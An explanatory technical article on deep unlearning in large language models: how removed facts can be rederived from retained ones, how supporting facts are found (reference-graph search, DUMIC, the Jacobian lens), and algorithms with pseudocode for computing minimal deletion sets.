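# Deletion sets for unlearned facts: stopping a language model from rederiving what was removed

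## Why deleting one fact is not enough

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it no longer holds some chosen information but keeps its other abilities. In a large language model, that information is often a single fact, which may still follow from other facts the model holds. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with an invented family. The target fact, the one to remove, is "Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross". The model also holds that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross. Even if an operator trains the model until it no longer names Wyatt as Camila's child, anyone can still ask it who Camila's husband and Wyatt's father are, and infer that Wyatt is her child.

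Wu and colleagues call unlearning superficial when it removes a fact but leaves others from which that fact can be deduced. They propose a stricter goal, deep unlearning, which also requires that the removed fact not follow from anything the model retains.

### What unlearning is for

Privacy law was the original motive for unlearning. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have their personal data erased, and machine learning researchers often read it as covering models trained on that data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that this reading is still in dispute. Copyright later became another motive. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) cites newspapers that have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their articles. It also mentions a fine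 of 15 million euros that Italy's data-protection authority imposed on OpenAI in 2024, and that OpenAI later overturned in court. Developers also want to remove hazardous knowledge, such as how to build biological or chemical weapons.

Researchers usually judge unlearning by comparing the result with a model that never saw the data. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, define unlearning as finding a model whose outputs are as close as possible to those of a model retrained from scratch without that data. Retraining a large model for every request would be far too expensive, so most methods adjust the existing model.

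For a fact like Camila's, though, even full retraining may not be enough. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) separates two goals that usually share a name. "Untraining" removes the effect of particular training examples, while "unlearning", which the paper defines more narrowly than usual, removes the knowledge or behaviour those examples represent. A model retrained without certain examples may still get them right, because it generalises from the examples that remain. Suppose the operator removes every sentence saying that Wyatt is Camila's child from the training data and retrains. The untraining is perfect, but the new model will still have read about her husband and about Wyatt's father, so it can still infer the fact. Bogen and colleagues make a similar point about images, noting that a model trained without any copyrighted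 picture of Spiderman may still produce pictures that resemble him. Deep unlearning requires removing knowledge, so a model retrained without the one stated fact is the wrong standard for it.

### Triples, rules and the deductive closure

Researchers write facts as triples of subject, relation and object so that they can define precisely when one fact follows from others. For example, (Camila, child, Wyatt) means that Camila's child is Wyatt. A set of triples forms a knowledge graph, where the nodes are entities such as people and places, and each triple is an edge between two nodes, labelled with the relation.

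Rules connect the triples. A rule has the form B1 ∧ ... ∧ Bn → A, where ∧ means "and", and where each B, like A, is a triple with variables in place of names. The rule behind the Camila example is

(X, husband, Z) ∧ (Y, father, Z) → (X, child, Y).

If X is Camila, Z is Xavier and Y is Wyatt, the two facts on the left of the rule imply the target fact on the right. Wu and colleagues built a test collection around such rules. It contains 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 fictitious people, along with 48 rules for deducing one family relationship from others.

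The deductive closure of a set of facts K under a set of rules R, written Ω(K, R), consists of K and every fact that can be derived from K by applying the rules repeatedly. One can compute it by starting with K, applying every rule, adding the results to the set, and repeating until no new facts appear.

Applying the rules repeatedly matters because a fact derived in one round can be used in the next. Suppose the model also holds (Wyatt, sister, Nora) and (Nora, father, Xavier), and an operator deletes both the target, (Camila, child, Wyatt), and the fact that Wyatt's father is Xavier. In the first round, the rule above combines Camila's husband with Nora's father and yields (Camila, child, Nora). In the second round, another rule from the collection, (A, child, C) ∧ (B, sister, C) → (A, child, B), combines that new fact with (Wyatt, sister, Nora) and restores the target, although no retained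 fact mentions both Camila and Wyatt. If the operator had deleted (Camila, husband, Xavier) instead of the fact about Wyatt's father, that would have blocked both this derivation and the direct one through Wyatt's father.

Each set of facts that together imply the target is a derivation of it, and the facts in a derivation are supporting facts. The definition of deep unlearning is then short. Let K be the facts the model holds beforehand, U the facts that the unlearning removes, and k the target. The method deeply unlearns k with respect to the rules R if

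k ∉ Ω(K ∖ U, R),

that is, if the target lies outside the deductive closure of the retained facts. The closure includes the retained facts themselves, so the condition also rules out direct recall. Unlearning is superficial when k is gone from K ∖ U but still lies in the closure. Any U that meets the condition is a deletion set. Deleting everything would meet it too, so in practice one looks for a minimal deletion set, from which no fact can go back without making the target derivable again.

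This definition gives a clear yes or no, but only relative to the list of rules. If a rule is missing, the derivations that need it go unnoticed. The rules also have to be reliable, and the one about Camila can fail, since Xavier could have had Wyatt with somebody else. Most inferences outside family trees are even less certain. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that no longer states that a certain person is a company's chief executive. The model may still retain the facts that this person oversees operations, attends board meetings and signs executive decisions. None of these facts proves that the person is chief executive, but together they make it a good guess.

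Wei and colleagues therefore replace the closure with a graded judgement. They attach a measure of the model's confidence to each fact and assume a judge, f, that scores how strongly a body of facts supports the target, e. Unlearning succeeds at level γ if f(G, e) ≤ γ, where G is everything the model still holds after unlearning. In practice, the judge has to be a human expert or a strong language model.

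In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) keep the confidence scores but return to explicit derivations. They consider supporting paths, which are derivations whose facts form a chain from the target's subject to its object. In their Harry Potter example, a model that no longer recalls that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings may still recall that Arthur is the father of both. A path needs all of its facts, so Wang and colleagues give it the confidence of its least confident fact. They require the confidence of the target and of every supporting path to be at or below a threshold. Superficial unlearning requires this only of the target.

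The three versions share a goal but differ in which cases they cover. Rules are exact and easy to check, but they suit domains such as kinship, where someone can write the rules down. The graded versions also cover the chief executive case, but they depend on a judge's opinion of which facts support which others.

### How the training works

A language model stores what it has learned in its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, whereas all of these definitions treat it as a list of entries that can be deleted one by one. Bogen and colleagues stress that nobody can cleanly locate one piece of information in the parameters and delete it. The operator instead writes the facts to remove as sentences or as questions with answers, which make up the forget set, and then changes the model so that it stops reproducing them. A few methods for doing this recur throughout the research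 on deep unlearning.

Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, raises the model's loss on the forget set, the texts it is meant to unlearn. The loss measures how badly the model predicts a text, and ordinary training lowers it. Because the loss has no upper limit, the method has no natural stopping point. Ren and colleagues describe it as highly sensitive to its settings and liable to damage the model's other abilities.

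Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the forget set as examples of answers to avoid, and measures progress against a frozen copy of the original model. For an answer y to a prompt x, it minimises

−(2/β) log σ(−β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))),

where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the current model and the original model assign to the answer, σ is the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−t)), and β is a positive constant, which Wu and colleagues set to 0.1. At the start the two probabilities are equal and NPO pushes the answer's log-probability down exactly as hard as gradient ascent does. The push weakens as the answer becomes less likely, and this slows the slide towards a broken model. A simplified variant, SimNPO, drops the frozen copy and works from the answer's log-probability, adjusted for its length.

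In the task vector method, the operator trains a copy of the model on the forget set until the copy overfits, then subtracts the resulting parameter change from the original: new parameters = original − α × (overfitted − original). A larger α removes more and does more damage. A related method, Who's Harry Potter, also starts from an overfitted copy. In the version Wu and colleagues test, it leaves the original parameters unchanged and lowers the probability of each next word that the overfitted copy favours more than the original does.

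Several variants also train on a retain set of facts to keep. They minimise the forgetting loss plus λ times a retaining loss, where λ sets the balance between the two. The retaining loss can be the ordinary training loss on the retain set, as in the versions of gradient ascent and NPO that Wang and colleagues call GA_GDR and NPO_GDR. Wei and colleagues test a similar combination called NegGrad+. The retaining loss can instead penalise drift from the original model's predictions on the retain set.

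These methods work only on the facts in the forget set, so an operator who wants deep unlearning has to find the supporting facts beforehand and add enough of them to block the deduction. The operator also has to check the retain set for supporting facts. If it contains (Camila, husband, Xavier), the training will reinforce a fact that the deduction needs.

### Who does the inferring

A removed fact can come back in two ways, and they call for somewhat different defences.

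One way a deleted fact can return is that the model infers it from other facts when somebody asks. Models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer have room to combine the facts they store. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) describes how a model could reach the right answer to a question about the band Oasis without storing that answer, by combining the facts that the band formed in Manchester, that the Boardwalk was a famous music club there in the 1990s, and that the club hosted early gigs by emerging bands. But the paper argues that thinking helps mainly by recovering facts that the model stores but fails to produce when asked directly. The two cases need different remedies in unlearning. Removing supporting facts will help if the model derived the answer. If the answer was in the parameters all along, the training hid it without removing it, and a deletion set of any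 size may leave it there.

It can be hard to tell from the outside whether a model has rederived a deleted fact or never lost it. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, cite a model that, after unlearning, could not give Tom Cruise's nationality but could still name the continent his country is in. It looks more as if the model was still using the nationality internally than deducing it from other facts. In their own tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, the unlearning method NPO cut accuracy by 72% on direct questions but by only 27% on questions that require reasoning backwards from a denied consequence.

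In the other case, an outsider does the reasoning. Wu and colleagues present the Camila example this way, with someone extracting the two retained facts from the model and drawing the conclusion alone. Wei and colleagues build the same threat into their definition, which requires that even a strong adversary who questions the model about related facts be unable to infer the target. The model's weakness at reasoning is no protection against this, because a person who asks both questions can connect Camila's husband with Wyatt's father even if a small model never does.

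The formal definition fits the outsider best, because the deductive closure assumes a reasoner who misses no deduction. If the target is outside the closure, the model cannot deduce it either, as long as it has only the listed rules to use. But the model may fail to deduce a target that is inside the closure, so it can pass a test that only asks it to deduce the target, even when an outsider could do so from the remaining facts.

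A user can also supply knowledge that the model lacks. In the extreme case, the user already has the removed material and pastes it into the prompt. *UnUnlearning* (2024) describes this route, which even exact removal from the parameters cannot block. The user learns nothing secret but gets a model that can work with the material again, which matters most for hazardous knowledge. More commonly, the user supplies one missing premise. Wei and colleagues give the example of a model that no longer stores the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano, but still stores the facts that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. Deleting either remaining fact would stop the model from deriving the removed one on its own, but most people already know that volcanic activity forms craters and can supply that premise, so only deleting the fact about the summit crater helps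 against a person asking questions.

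## Finding the facts from which the model could infer the target

To remove a fact deeply, an operator first needs a list of the facts in the model that support it. Wu and colleagues could easily make this list for their invented family because they wrote every fact and rule and taught the facts to the models they tested. Nobody has such a list for a model trained on the open internet. The operator has to question the model, follow connections from one entity to the next, and use a standard of inference to decide which combinations of facts imply the target.

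### Three standards of inference

If the rules are fixed and the operator knows the facts, a program can do the search. It matches the target against the right-hand side of each rule, looks up the facts that would satisfy the left-hand side, and repeats this for any of those facts that follow from others. Getting the facts is harder. Wu and colleagues considered using real knowledge bases but found them noisy and incomplete. For example, one country was sometimes listed as the neighbour of another but not the reverse. They also found it hard to word a question that reliably shows whether a model holds a given fact.

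Wei and colleagues' test, f(G, e) ≤ γ, uses a judge's score and needs no rules, but nobody can list G, everything the model still holds. They therefore give the judge only the facts on short routes from the target's subject to its object. The judge returns a whole number from 0 (no possible inference) to 5 (very strong support), and a score of 3 or more means that one could reasonably infer the target. Its instructions call for a 5 when several confident chains of two or three facts together support the target, even if no single fact states it. However, the score doesn't identify which facts the operator should delete.

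Wang and colleagues' method, Deep Unlearning via Minimum Inferential Cuts (DUMIC), uses the paths by which the model could infer the target to choose which facts to delete. A path counts only as much as its lowest-confidence fact, so the operator can block it by lowering the confidence of at least one of its facts to the threshold γ. A minimum-cut algorithm can pick the combination of facts with the lowest total weight that blocks every path.

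### What a threshold on each path misses

Using the lowest confidence among a path's facts as the confidence for the whole path is cautious. If the model holds two facts in a path with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, the path gets 0.8, although the chance that both hold would be only 0.72 if they were independent. The error goes the other way across paths, because the standard applies to each path separately and doesn't add them up.

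Suppose γ is 0.1 and ten independent clues each establish the target with probability 0.1. Each clue passes on its own, but the probability that at least one establishes the target is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. Seven such clues are enough to raise this probability above 0.5.

The same choice comes up when researchers predict missing facts in a knowledge graph. In *On the Aggregation of Rules for Knowledge Graph Completion*, Betz, Lüdtke and colleagues (2023) give an example in which three rules predict that Anna works for Google, with confidences of 0.64, 0.44 and 0.41. The first relies on her internship there, the second on her studies in the city where the company is located, and the third on her university's cooperation with Google. Taking only the strongest rule gives 0.64. The "noisy-or" formula, which treats the rules as independent, gives 1 − 0.36 × 0.56 × 0.59, or about 0.88.

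Independence is a strong assumption, though. Betz and colleagues point out that universities tend to cooperate with companies nearby, so the second and third rules partly overlap. According to *SAFRAN* (2021), noisy-or did worse in practice than taking the strongest rule, because most rules learned from real data overlap in this way. If the ten clues in the example are all versions of the same clue, the true probability stays at 0.1. Supporting paths often overlap too, since many run through the same few people or places.

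An operator who doesn't know how far the paths overlap can divide the threshold by the number of paths. With ten paths and a limit of 0.1 on the total, each path would have to stay at or below 0.01. The chance that at least one path succeeds is then at most 0.1, whether or not the paths are independent, because it can't exceed the sum of their probabilities. However, the operator has to suppress many facts that the model barely holds. These weak facts do matter in practice. When Wei and colleagues counted only facts that a model held with high confidence, the same unlearning looked more successful.

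### Searching with a reference graph

Wei and colleagues built their search to test models after unlearning, but an operator can also run it beforehand. Because a model has no index of the entities it knows, the search uses a public knowledge graph to choose what to ask the model about. They mention Wikidata as one possible graph, but their experiments use YAGO3-10, which draws on Wikipedia, Wikidata and the lexical database WordNet. It contains over a million triples, 123,182 entities and 37 types of relation.

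In their example, the target is (Paris, capital of, France). The program starts at Paris and collects every entity within three edges of it in the reference graph. It queries the model about possible relations between Paris and each of these entities, and keeps the triples that the model confirms. One of them might be (Paris, hosts, Élysée Palace). The program then does the same from each entity it has reached. Next it queries the model about relations from these entities to France, which could yield (Élysée Palace, seat of government of, France). Finally it discards every triple that isn't on a route of at most three facts from Paris to France. Because the program searches up to three edges away and tests relations that the reference graph doesn't record, it can find a fact missing from that graph if the fact's entities are close together there.

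The model answers each question with Yes, No or Unknown. Offering "Unknown" made its answers more cautious and more accurate. Wei and colleagues chose the wording of the questions by testing candidate templates, written by GPT-4, on 370 true and 370 false triples. They also tried having the model pick suitable relations from a list, but it often produced relations that did not hold.

The program keeps a triple if Yes is the most probable answer and the entropy of the three answers is at most 1 bit. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are:

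H = −(p_yes log₂ p_yes + p_no log₂ p_no + p_unknown log₂ p_unknown).

The entropy is 0 bits when the model is certain and about 1.58 when all three answers are equally likely. A limit of 1 bit is lenient, and it produces odd results in some cases. A triple passes if the model gives Yes barely more than 50% and No the rest. But if the model gives Yes 75% and splits the remainder evenly between No and Unknown, the entropy is 1.06 bits and the triple fails, even though the model is more confident that the fact is true. A lenient limit suits a search for supporting facts, because wrongly including a fact adds some work, while missing one can leave the target inferable. But an operator who worries about missed facts might do better to set a minimum probability for Yes.

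The search took roughly 20 seconds per target on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba.

### Searching with the model's own answers

A public reference graph is of little help if the target concerns a private person, who probably isn't in it. DUMIC instead uses the model's own answers to decide where to look. It searches breadth-first, exploring all chains of one fact before any chain of two, and so on up to a maximum length. The search builds a tree in which each node stores an entity and the chain of facts that led to it from the target's subject, so an entity reached by two different chains appears twice.

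For each node, the search goes through these steps:

1. It asks the model for facts about the current entity and extracts the names in the answer.
2. It adds names that the answer doesn't mention but that a decoding method, the Jacobian lens, finds in the model's intermediate layers.
3. For each name, it asks the model whether a relation connects it to the current entity, and if so which one. If the model gives a relation, the new fact extends the chain. If not, the search drops the name.
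4. When a chain reaches the target's object, the search records it as a candidate path. At the last permitted step it skips the hunt for new names and only asks whether the current entity has a relation to the object.

A path of facts can connect the two ends of the target without supporting it. In the Harry Potter books, Ron is Harry's friend and Harry marries Ginny, which links Ron to Ginny without implying that they are siblings. Wang and colleagues therefore show each candidate path to a language model, which decides from those facts alone whether they support the target. The facts on the paths that pass form the supporting subgraph. The model due to undergo unlearning then answers a multiple-choice question about each of these facts, with four possible answers and "Unknown". A fact stays in the subgraph only if the model picks the right answer with enough confidence.

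### The Jacobian lens

A model's answer names only some of the entities it could connect to a person. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. After the last layer, it multiplies this list by a matrix, W_U, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens, the simplest way to read an earlier layer, applies these same steps to that layer's numbers. This often fails because earlier layers don't yet store information in the form these steps require.

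The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, first translates the numbers into that form. Let h_ℓ be the list of numbers at layer ℓ. The translation is a matrix J_ℓ that records how a small change at layer ℓ shifts the final layer's numbers, both for the same token and for later ones, averaged over many prompts and positions. The readout is

softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)),

where norm is the model's usual rescaling step and softmax turns scores into probabilities. If J_ℓ leaves the numbers unchanged, this is just the logit lens. The tokens at the top of the readout are those that the layer's contents make the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text.

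In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B complete a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity is strong enough to trap light. The answer is "event horizon", and to reach it the model should first represent the concept of a black hole. At layer 24, the Jacobian lens ranked the token "black" eighth, although the answer doesn't contain it. DUMIC needs such intermediate steps because they make up a supporting path. The tuned lens, another decoding method, suits this search less well because, according to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), it tends to skip the intermediate concepts and show the final answer.

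The lens is approximate because it describes everything that happens after layer ℓ with a single matrix. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, measured the error on Qwen3-8B and found that it shrinks as layer ℓ gets closer to the output, which helps explain why the lens fails in early layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also notes that the lens works best within a certain range of layers. Wang and colleagues inspect three layers but take names only from the last. They read the lens at the tokens of the first three facts in the model's answer, ignore tokens with a probability below 0.0001, and accept at most three new names for each of those facts. They allow each entity at most 50 candidates, and names from the answer itself come first.

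The lens reads single tokens, but many names consist of several, so DUMIC has to turn a fragment into a full name before it can query a relation. Gong and colleagues found that five models, given the correct first token and the original sentence, completed the concept in 89.9% of cases. Finding the right first token is harder. When their method had to find the whole concept using the Jacobian lens, the correct one was among the top ten results for only 36.6% of test sentences.

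### Calibrating the model's confidence

Both searches use the model's answer probabilities to decide whether it holds a fact, so these probabilities have to be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers given a probability of 0.8 are correct, and likewise for every other probability. Researchers measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They sort the model's answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. A model can have a low error and still be poorly informed. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a classifier that always gives the overall share of true cases as its probability is perfectly calibrated, even though it can't tell a true case from a false one.

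The usual correction is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw answer scores by a number τ before turning them into probabilities. A τ above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, and a τ below 1 moves them apart. The order of the answers stays the same. With two possible answers and τ = 1.6, for example, a probability of 0.90 becomes about 0.80.

Wang and colleagues fitted the temperature τ on 200 true and 200 false triples for each of their two models. It was 1.6 for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B and 1.3 for Google's Gemma4-31B-Base, so both had been overconfident. On a separate set of 100 true and 100 false triples, Qwen's calibration error fell from 0.144 to 0.062, while Gemma's hardly changed, going from 0.077 to 0.075. Wei and colleagues found that LLaMA3-8B-Instruct was underconfident, with a calibration error of 0.475, which temperature scaling reduced to 0.031.

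An average error of 0.06 is small enough to separate facts firmly stored in a model from facts absent from it, but far too large to enforce the limit of 0.01 per path that ten paths might require. The correction also may not work for other subjects. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that a fitted temperature is highly specific to its dataset and generalises poorly, so an operator who has calibrated a model on facts about Harry Potter should recalibrate it before searching for somebody's medical history.

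### How much the search finds

To measure how many paths DUMIC misses, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro extract a reference graph of 1,862 entities and 4,122 triples from the seven Harry Potter novels. For each model they tested, they chose as targets the 100 facts that the model knew and that had the most supporting paths in this graph. They compared a search that used only names from the model's answers with one that also used the Jacobian lens.

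| Model | Source of paths | Candidate paths | Paths kept | Targets covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B-Base | Answers only | 1,018 | 828 | 76% |
| Gemma4-31B-Base | Answers and lens | 2,632 | 1,376 | 93% |
| Gemma4-31B-Base | Reference graph | not given | 2,794 | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Answers only | 2,407 | 2,218 | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Answers and lens | 3,343 | 2,618 | 96% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Reference graph | not given | 3,197 | 100% |

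The lens helped on both models, but more on Gemma, whose answers alone had led to far fewer paths. Its suggestions were less reliable than the names in the answers, so the later checks on relations and paths are essential. On Gemma, 81% of the candidate paths from the answer-only search survived the checks, while the lens added 1,614 candidates but only 548 surviving paths, about a third.

The coverage percentages look better than the path counts. On Gemma, the search with the lens kept 1,376 paths, while the reference graph contained 2,794 whose facts the model knew, so the search missed at least half of those. On Qwen it missed at least 18%. It may have missed more, because some of the paths it kept may not be in the reference graph. The reference graph's 100% coverage follows from how Wang and colleagues chose the targets. They suspect that coverage is lower for targets with fewer known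 paths, since targets with many are relatively easy to cover.

In a separate measurement over 200 targets, the search with DUMIC took 80 seconds per target on Qwen and 158 on Gemma, using Nvidia A100 chips. It kept an average of 20 paths per target on Qwen and 16 on Gemma. At the Qwen speed, 10,000 removal requests would take about nine days of continuous searching. A single request might take longer than these averages, because the program reuses information about an entity when it searches for other targets.

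### How the search fails

A target can count as covered even when the search has missed some paths to it, and the model can infer the target from a single intact path. Some missed paths are harmless because they share a fact with a path the search found, and deleting that fact cuts both. For example, if many of the paths between two Weasleys run through Arthur, a few deletions may also block paths the search missed, but the operator can't rely on this.

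Some paths are hard to find because the model holds facts that it never states. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 factual questions and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They also trained a simple classifier to recognise correct answers from the model's internal activations. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The classifier also detected knowledge that the model did not reveal when asked whether a proposed answer was true. Both searches can therefore miss such facts, because they accept a fact only if the model confirms it when asked. An outsider who only asks questions could make little use of these facts, but the model might still use them while reasoning. The models in this study are small and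 old, and newer ones may have fewer such facts.

Aliases cause a different kind of error. Lily Evans and Lily Potter are the same person, and a search that treats them as two people may follow a chain to one name and fail to continue it from the other. Wang and colleagues merged such names when they built their reference graph. Relations can have aliases too. YAGO3-10 has one relation for where somebody was born and another for their place of birth, so an operator who deletes a fact under one label must also check the other.

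Reference graphs also have gaps. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may lack entities and relations that the model knows, and their program never queries an entity that is missing from the graph. DUMIC does not search the Harry Potter graph, but Wang and colleagues measure its coverage against that graph, so a path missing from both the graph and the search results isn't counted as missed. A model may well have learned facts from the films or fan sites that are not in the novels.

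The search can also pick up false statements. In one case Wei and colleagues describe, the target was the fact that Mooresville is in Iredell County, North Carolina. One route the program found included the false statement that Mecklenburg County is in Pineville, when Pineville is a town in that county. Such errors can still matter for unlearning, since a model may reach a true conclusion from a false premise.

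Finally, both searches look for chains of facts, so they can miss derivations that have another shape. Qian and colleagues found that the type of reasoning affects how well unlearning works. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one method scored 63.5 for forgetting on the type of question that researchers usually test, but only 27.6 on another type. Even the Camila example does not quite fit the search by Wei and colleagues, which follows each fact from its subject to its object. From Camila, the search reaches her husband, Xavier, and then queries the model about facts that have Xavier as their subject. It would find the link if the model confirms that Xavier's child is Wyatt, but it never queries the fact the model was taught, that Wyatt's father is Xavier.

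Clues that only work together, like the three about the chief executive, are even harder to find. DUMIC checks one path at a time, so it may reject each clue as too weak and never consider the three together. The judge used by Wei and colleagues would receive all three together if the model holds them as relations between the person and the company. But their search also discards facts that the judge would need. Suppose the target is that Nora is Wyatt's older sister. This follows from the fact that she is his sister and from their two birth years. The last step of the search removes every fact that is not on a route between the two people, and a birth year connects a person only to a number, so the judge never gets the birth years.

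## Computing a minimal deletion set

After the search, the operator must decide which of the facts found in the model to delete. Deleting every supporting fact would block the inference, but would also discard true knowledge that the model could have kept. If the operator can write down the rules of inference, a program can find a deletion set that contains no unnecessary facts. Logicians know an older form of this task as belief contraction.

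As before, K is the set of facts the model holds, R the list of rules, k the target and Ω the deductive closure. A set U of facts from K is a minimal deletion set if

k ∉ Ω(K ∖ U, R), but k ∈ Ω(K ∖ U′, R) for every U′ that is smaller than U and contained in it.

In words, deleting U makes the target underivable, and deleting only part of U does not.

### The Camila example in full

Suppose the model holds five facts about the invented family.

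| Label | Fact | In words |
|---|---|---|
| k | (Camila, child, Wyatt) | Camila's child is Wyatt (the target) |
| M | (Wyatt, mother, Camila) | Wyatt's mother is Camila |
| A | (Wyatt, father, Xavier) | Wyatt's father is Xavier |
| B | (Camila, husband, Xavier) | Camila's husband is Xavier |
| D | (Xavier, wife, Camila) | Xavier's wife is Camila |

For these people, the rules are M → k, B ∧ A → k, B → D and D → B. The last two mean that the husband fact and the wife fact imply each other.

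The target has four derivations without superfluous facts: {k}, {M}, {A, B} and {A, D}. The last takes two steps, since D gives B, and A and B then give k. A deletion set has to remove at least one fact from each of the four. A conclusion survives a deletion exactly when the retained facts still contain a complete derivation, which *Causality and Minimal Supports in Recursive Datalog* (2026) proves in general for positive Datalog, a database language whose rules have the same form as these.

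Since k and M each give the target alone, both have to go. To break {A, B} and {A, D}, the operator can delete A, which is in both, or delete B and D. So there are two minimal deletion sets:

- {k, M, A}, which leaves the model with the marriage, B and D.
- {k, M, B, D}, which leaves it with Wyatt's father, A.

Both sets are minimal, even though the first has three facts and the second has four, so a minimal set need not be the smallest. If B goes back into the model alongside A, the target follows immediately. If D goes back, the model can rederive B and then the target. An operator may prefer the larger set, for example if other people's records depend on who Wyatt's father is. Finding the smallest set is NP-hard in general, but finding some minimal set is easy.

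### Building a deletion set

Wu and colleagues divide the work among three algorithms. The first builds a deletion set that may still contain unnecessary facts. It keeps a list of facts that must become underivable, starting with only the target. For each way a rule could produce a listed fact, the algorithm checks whether at least one of the facts the rule needs is also on the list, and adds one at random if none is. It then does the same for each fact it adds.

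```
BUILD(K, R, k)
  C = Ω(K, R)
  L = {k}; to_do = {k}
  while to_do is not empty:
    take a fact f out of to_do
    for each rule application b1 ∧ ... ∧ bn → f with b1, ..., bn in C:
      if none of b1, ..., bn is in L:
        pick one of them at random
        add it to L and to to_do
  return the facts of L that are in K
```

In the Camila example, the program starts with k. The rule M → k has only M as a premise, so the program adds M. For B ∧ A → k, it picks A or B, each with probability one half. If it picks A, it is finished, because no rule produces A or M, and the result is {k, M, A}. If it picks B, it also adds D, because of the rule D → B. The rule B → D requires no further additions because B is already on the list, so the result is {k, M, B, D}.

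The example also shows why the program can't stop after one round. If it picked B and stopped, it would return {k, M, B}. The model would keep A and D, so anyone could infer Camila's husband from Xavier's wife and then derive the target again.

The list can contain facts that the model doesn't hold. Take the earlier variant with Wyatt's sister Nora, whose father is also Xavier, and suppose that the model doesn't hold M or D. One derivation uses the fact that Camila's child is Nora, which the model doesn't hold but can derive. If the program blocks this intermediate fact, it also has to block the facts it is derived from. The program therefore works with the whole closure, C, and compares the list with K only at the end.

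The finished list is always a deletion set. For every rule application that yields a listed fact, the program ensures that at least one of the facts it needs is also on the list, so no rule can produce a listed fact from the unlisted facts in C. The model retains only unlisted facts, so applying the rules repeatedly can only produce more unlisted facts, never the target, which is on the list. The program always stops because C is finite and each fact joins the list at most once.

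This procedure avoids listing the derivations, since there may be far too many to list. *Causality and Minimal Supports in Recursive Datalog* gives the example of a network with a start, an end and r stages in between. Each stage has two points, and every point has a link to both points of the next stage. The network needs 4r facts, but it has 2ʳ routes from start to end, and each route is a separate derivation of the conclusion that the end can be reached from the start. With 30 stages, there are 120 facts and more than a billion derivations. After computing the closure, BUILD would go through at most 120 rule applications.

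Cyclic rules cause no trouble either. If B and D can each be derived from the other, a proof of k from A and B can be extended without end by deriving B from D, D from B, and so on. *Causality and Minimal Supports in Recursive Datalog* describes a similar case in which a conclusion has infinitely many proofs but only one derivation without superfluous facts. Only derivations without superfluous facts matter for deletion.

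### Pruning it in one pass

The random choices can make BUILD delete too much. In the variant with Nora, suppose it picks the fact about Wyatt's father to break the direct derivation. It then picks the intermediate fact that Camila's child is Nora to break the other derivation, and the marriage to block that intermediate fact. The resulting set contains the target, the fact about Wyatt's father and the marriage. But both derivations need the marriage, so BUILD didn't have to delete the fact about Wyatt's father.

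The second algorithm removes such excess. It tries putting each fact back, and leaves it in the model if the target stays underivable.

```
PRUNE(K, R, k, U)
  for each fact f in U, in random order:
    if k is not in Ω((K ∖ U) ∪ {f}, R):
      remove f from U
  return U
```

In the variant with Nora, the procedure restores the fact about Wyatt's father and leaves the marriage deleted. It never restores the target, because the target would then be among the retained facts.

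One pass through the set is enough. The program doesn't need to retest earlier facts after putting later ones back, because adding facts can't shrink the closure. Suppose the program tested f early on and found that f, together with the facts retained at that moment, implied the target. By the end of the pass the model retains all of those facts and perhaps more, so putting f back would still make the target derivable. Putting back several of the facts that are still deleted would also make the target derivable, since restoring even one of them does.

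This argument depends very little on the details of facts and rules. Marques-Silva and Janota (2014), in *Computing Minimal Sets on Propositional Formulae I*, call a yes-or-no property of sets monotone if enlarging a set can't change the property from true to false. "Deleting this set makes the target underivable" is monotone. They show that many problems in logic, such as finding a minimal group of clauses that contradict one another, amount to finding a minimal set with some monotone property. Methods devised for those problems, including faster ones, therefore also work for deletion sets.

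PRUNE computes one closure for every fact in the set, which is fast for a family of 100 people but could be slow for a large knowledge graph. Putting half of the set back at once could save time. If the target still can't be derived, one test has shown that none of those facts needs to be deleted. Otherwise, the program has to split that half further, and the method saves little time when most of the facts do need to be deleted.

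### Sampling many minimal sets

A single run finds one minimal deletion set, but there may be many. Suppose n pairs of facts each imply the target and no fact belongs to two pairs. A minimal deletion set contains the target, if the model holds it, and one fact from each pair, so there are 2ⁿ such sets. With 20 pairs, or 40 facts, there are more than a million.

The third algorithm runs the other two repeatedly with different random seeds and collects the distinct results.

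```
SAMPLE(K, R, k, N)
  found = {}
  for seed = 1, ..., N:
    start the random number generator from seed
    add PRUNE(K, R, k, BUILD(K, R, k)) to found
  return found
```

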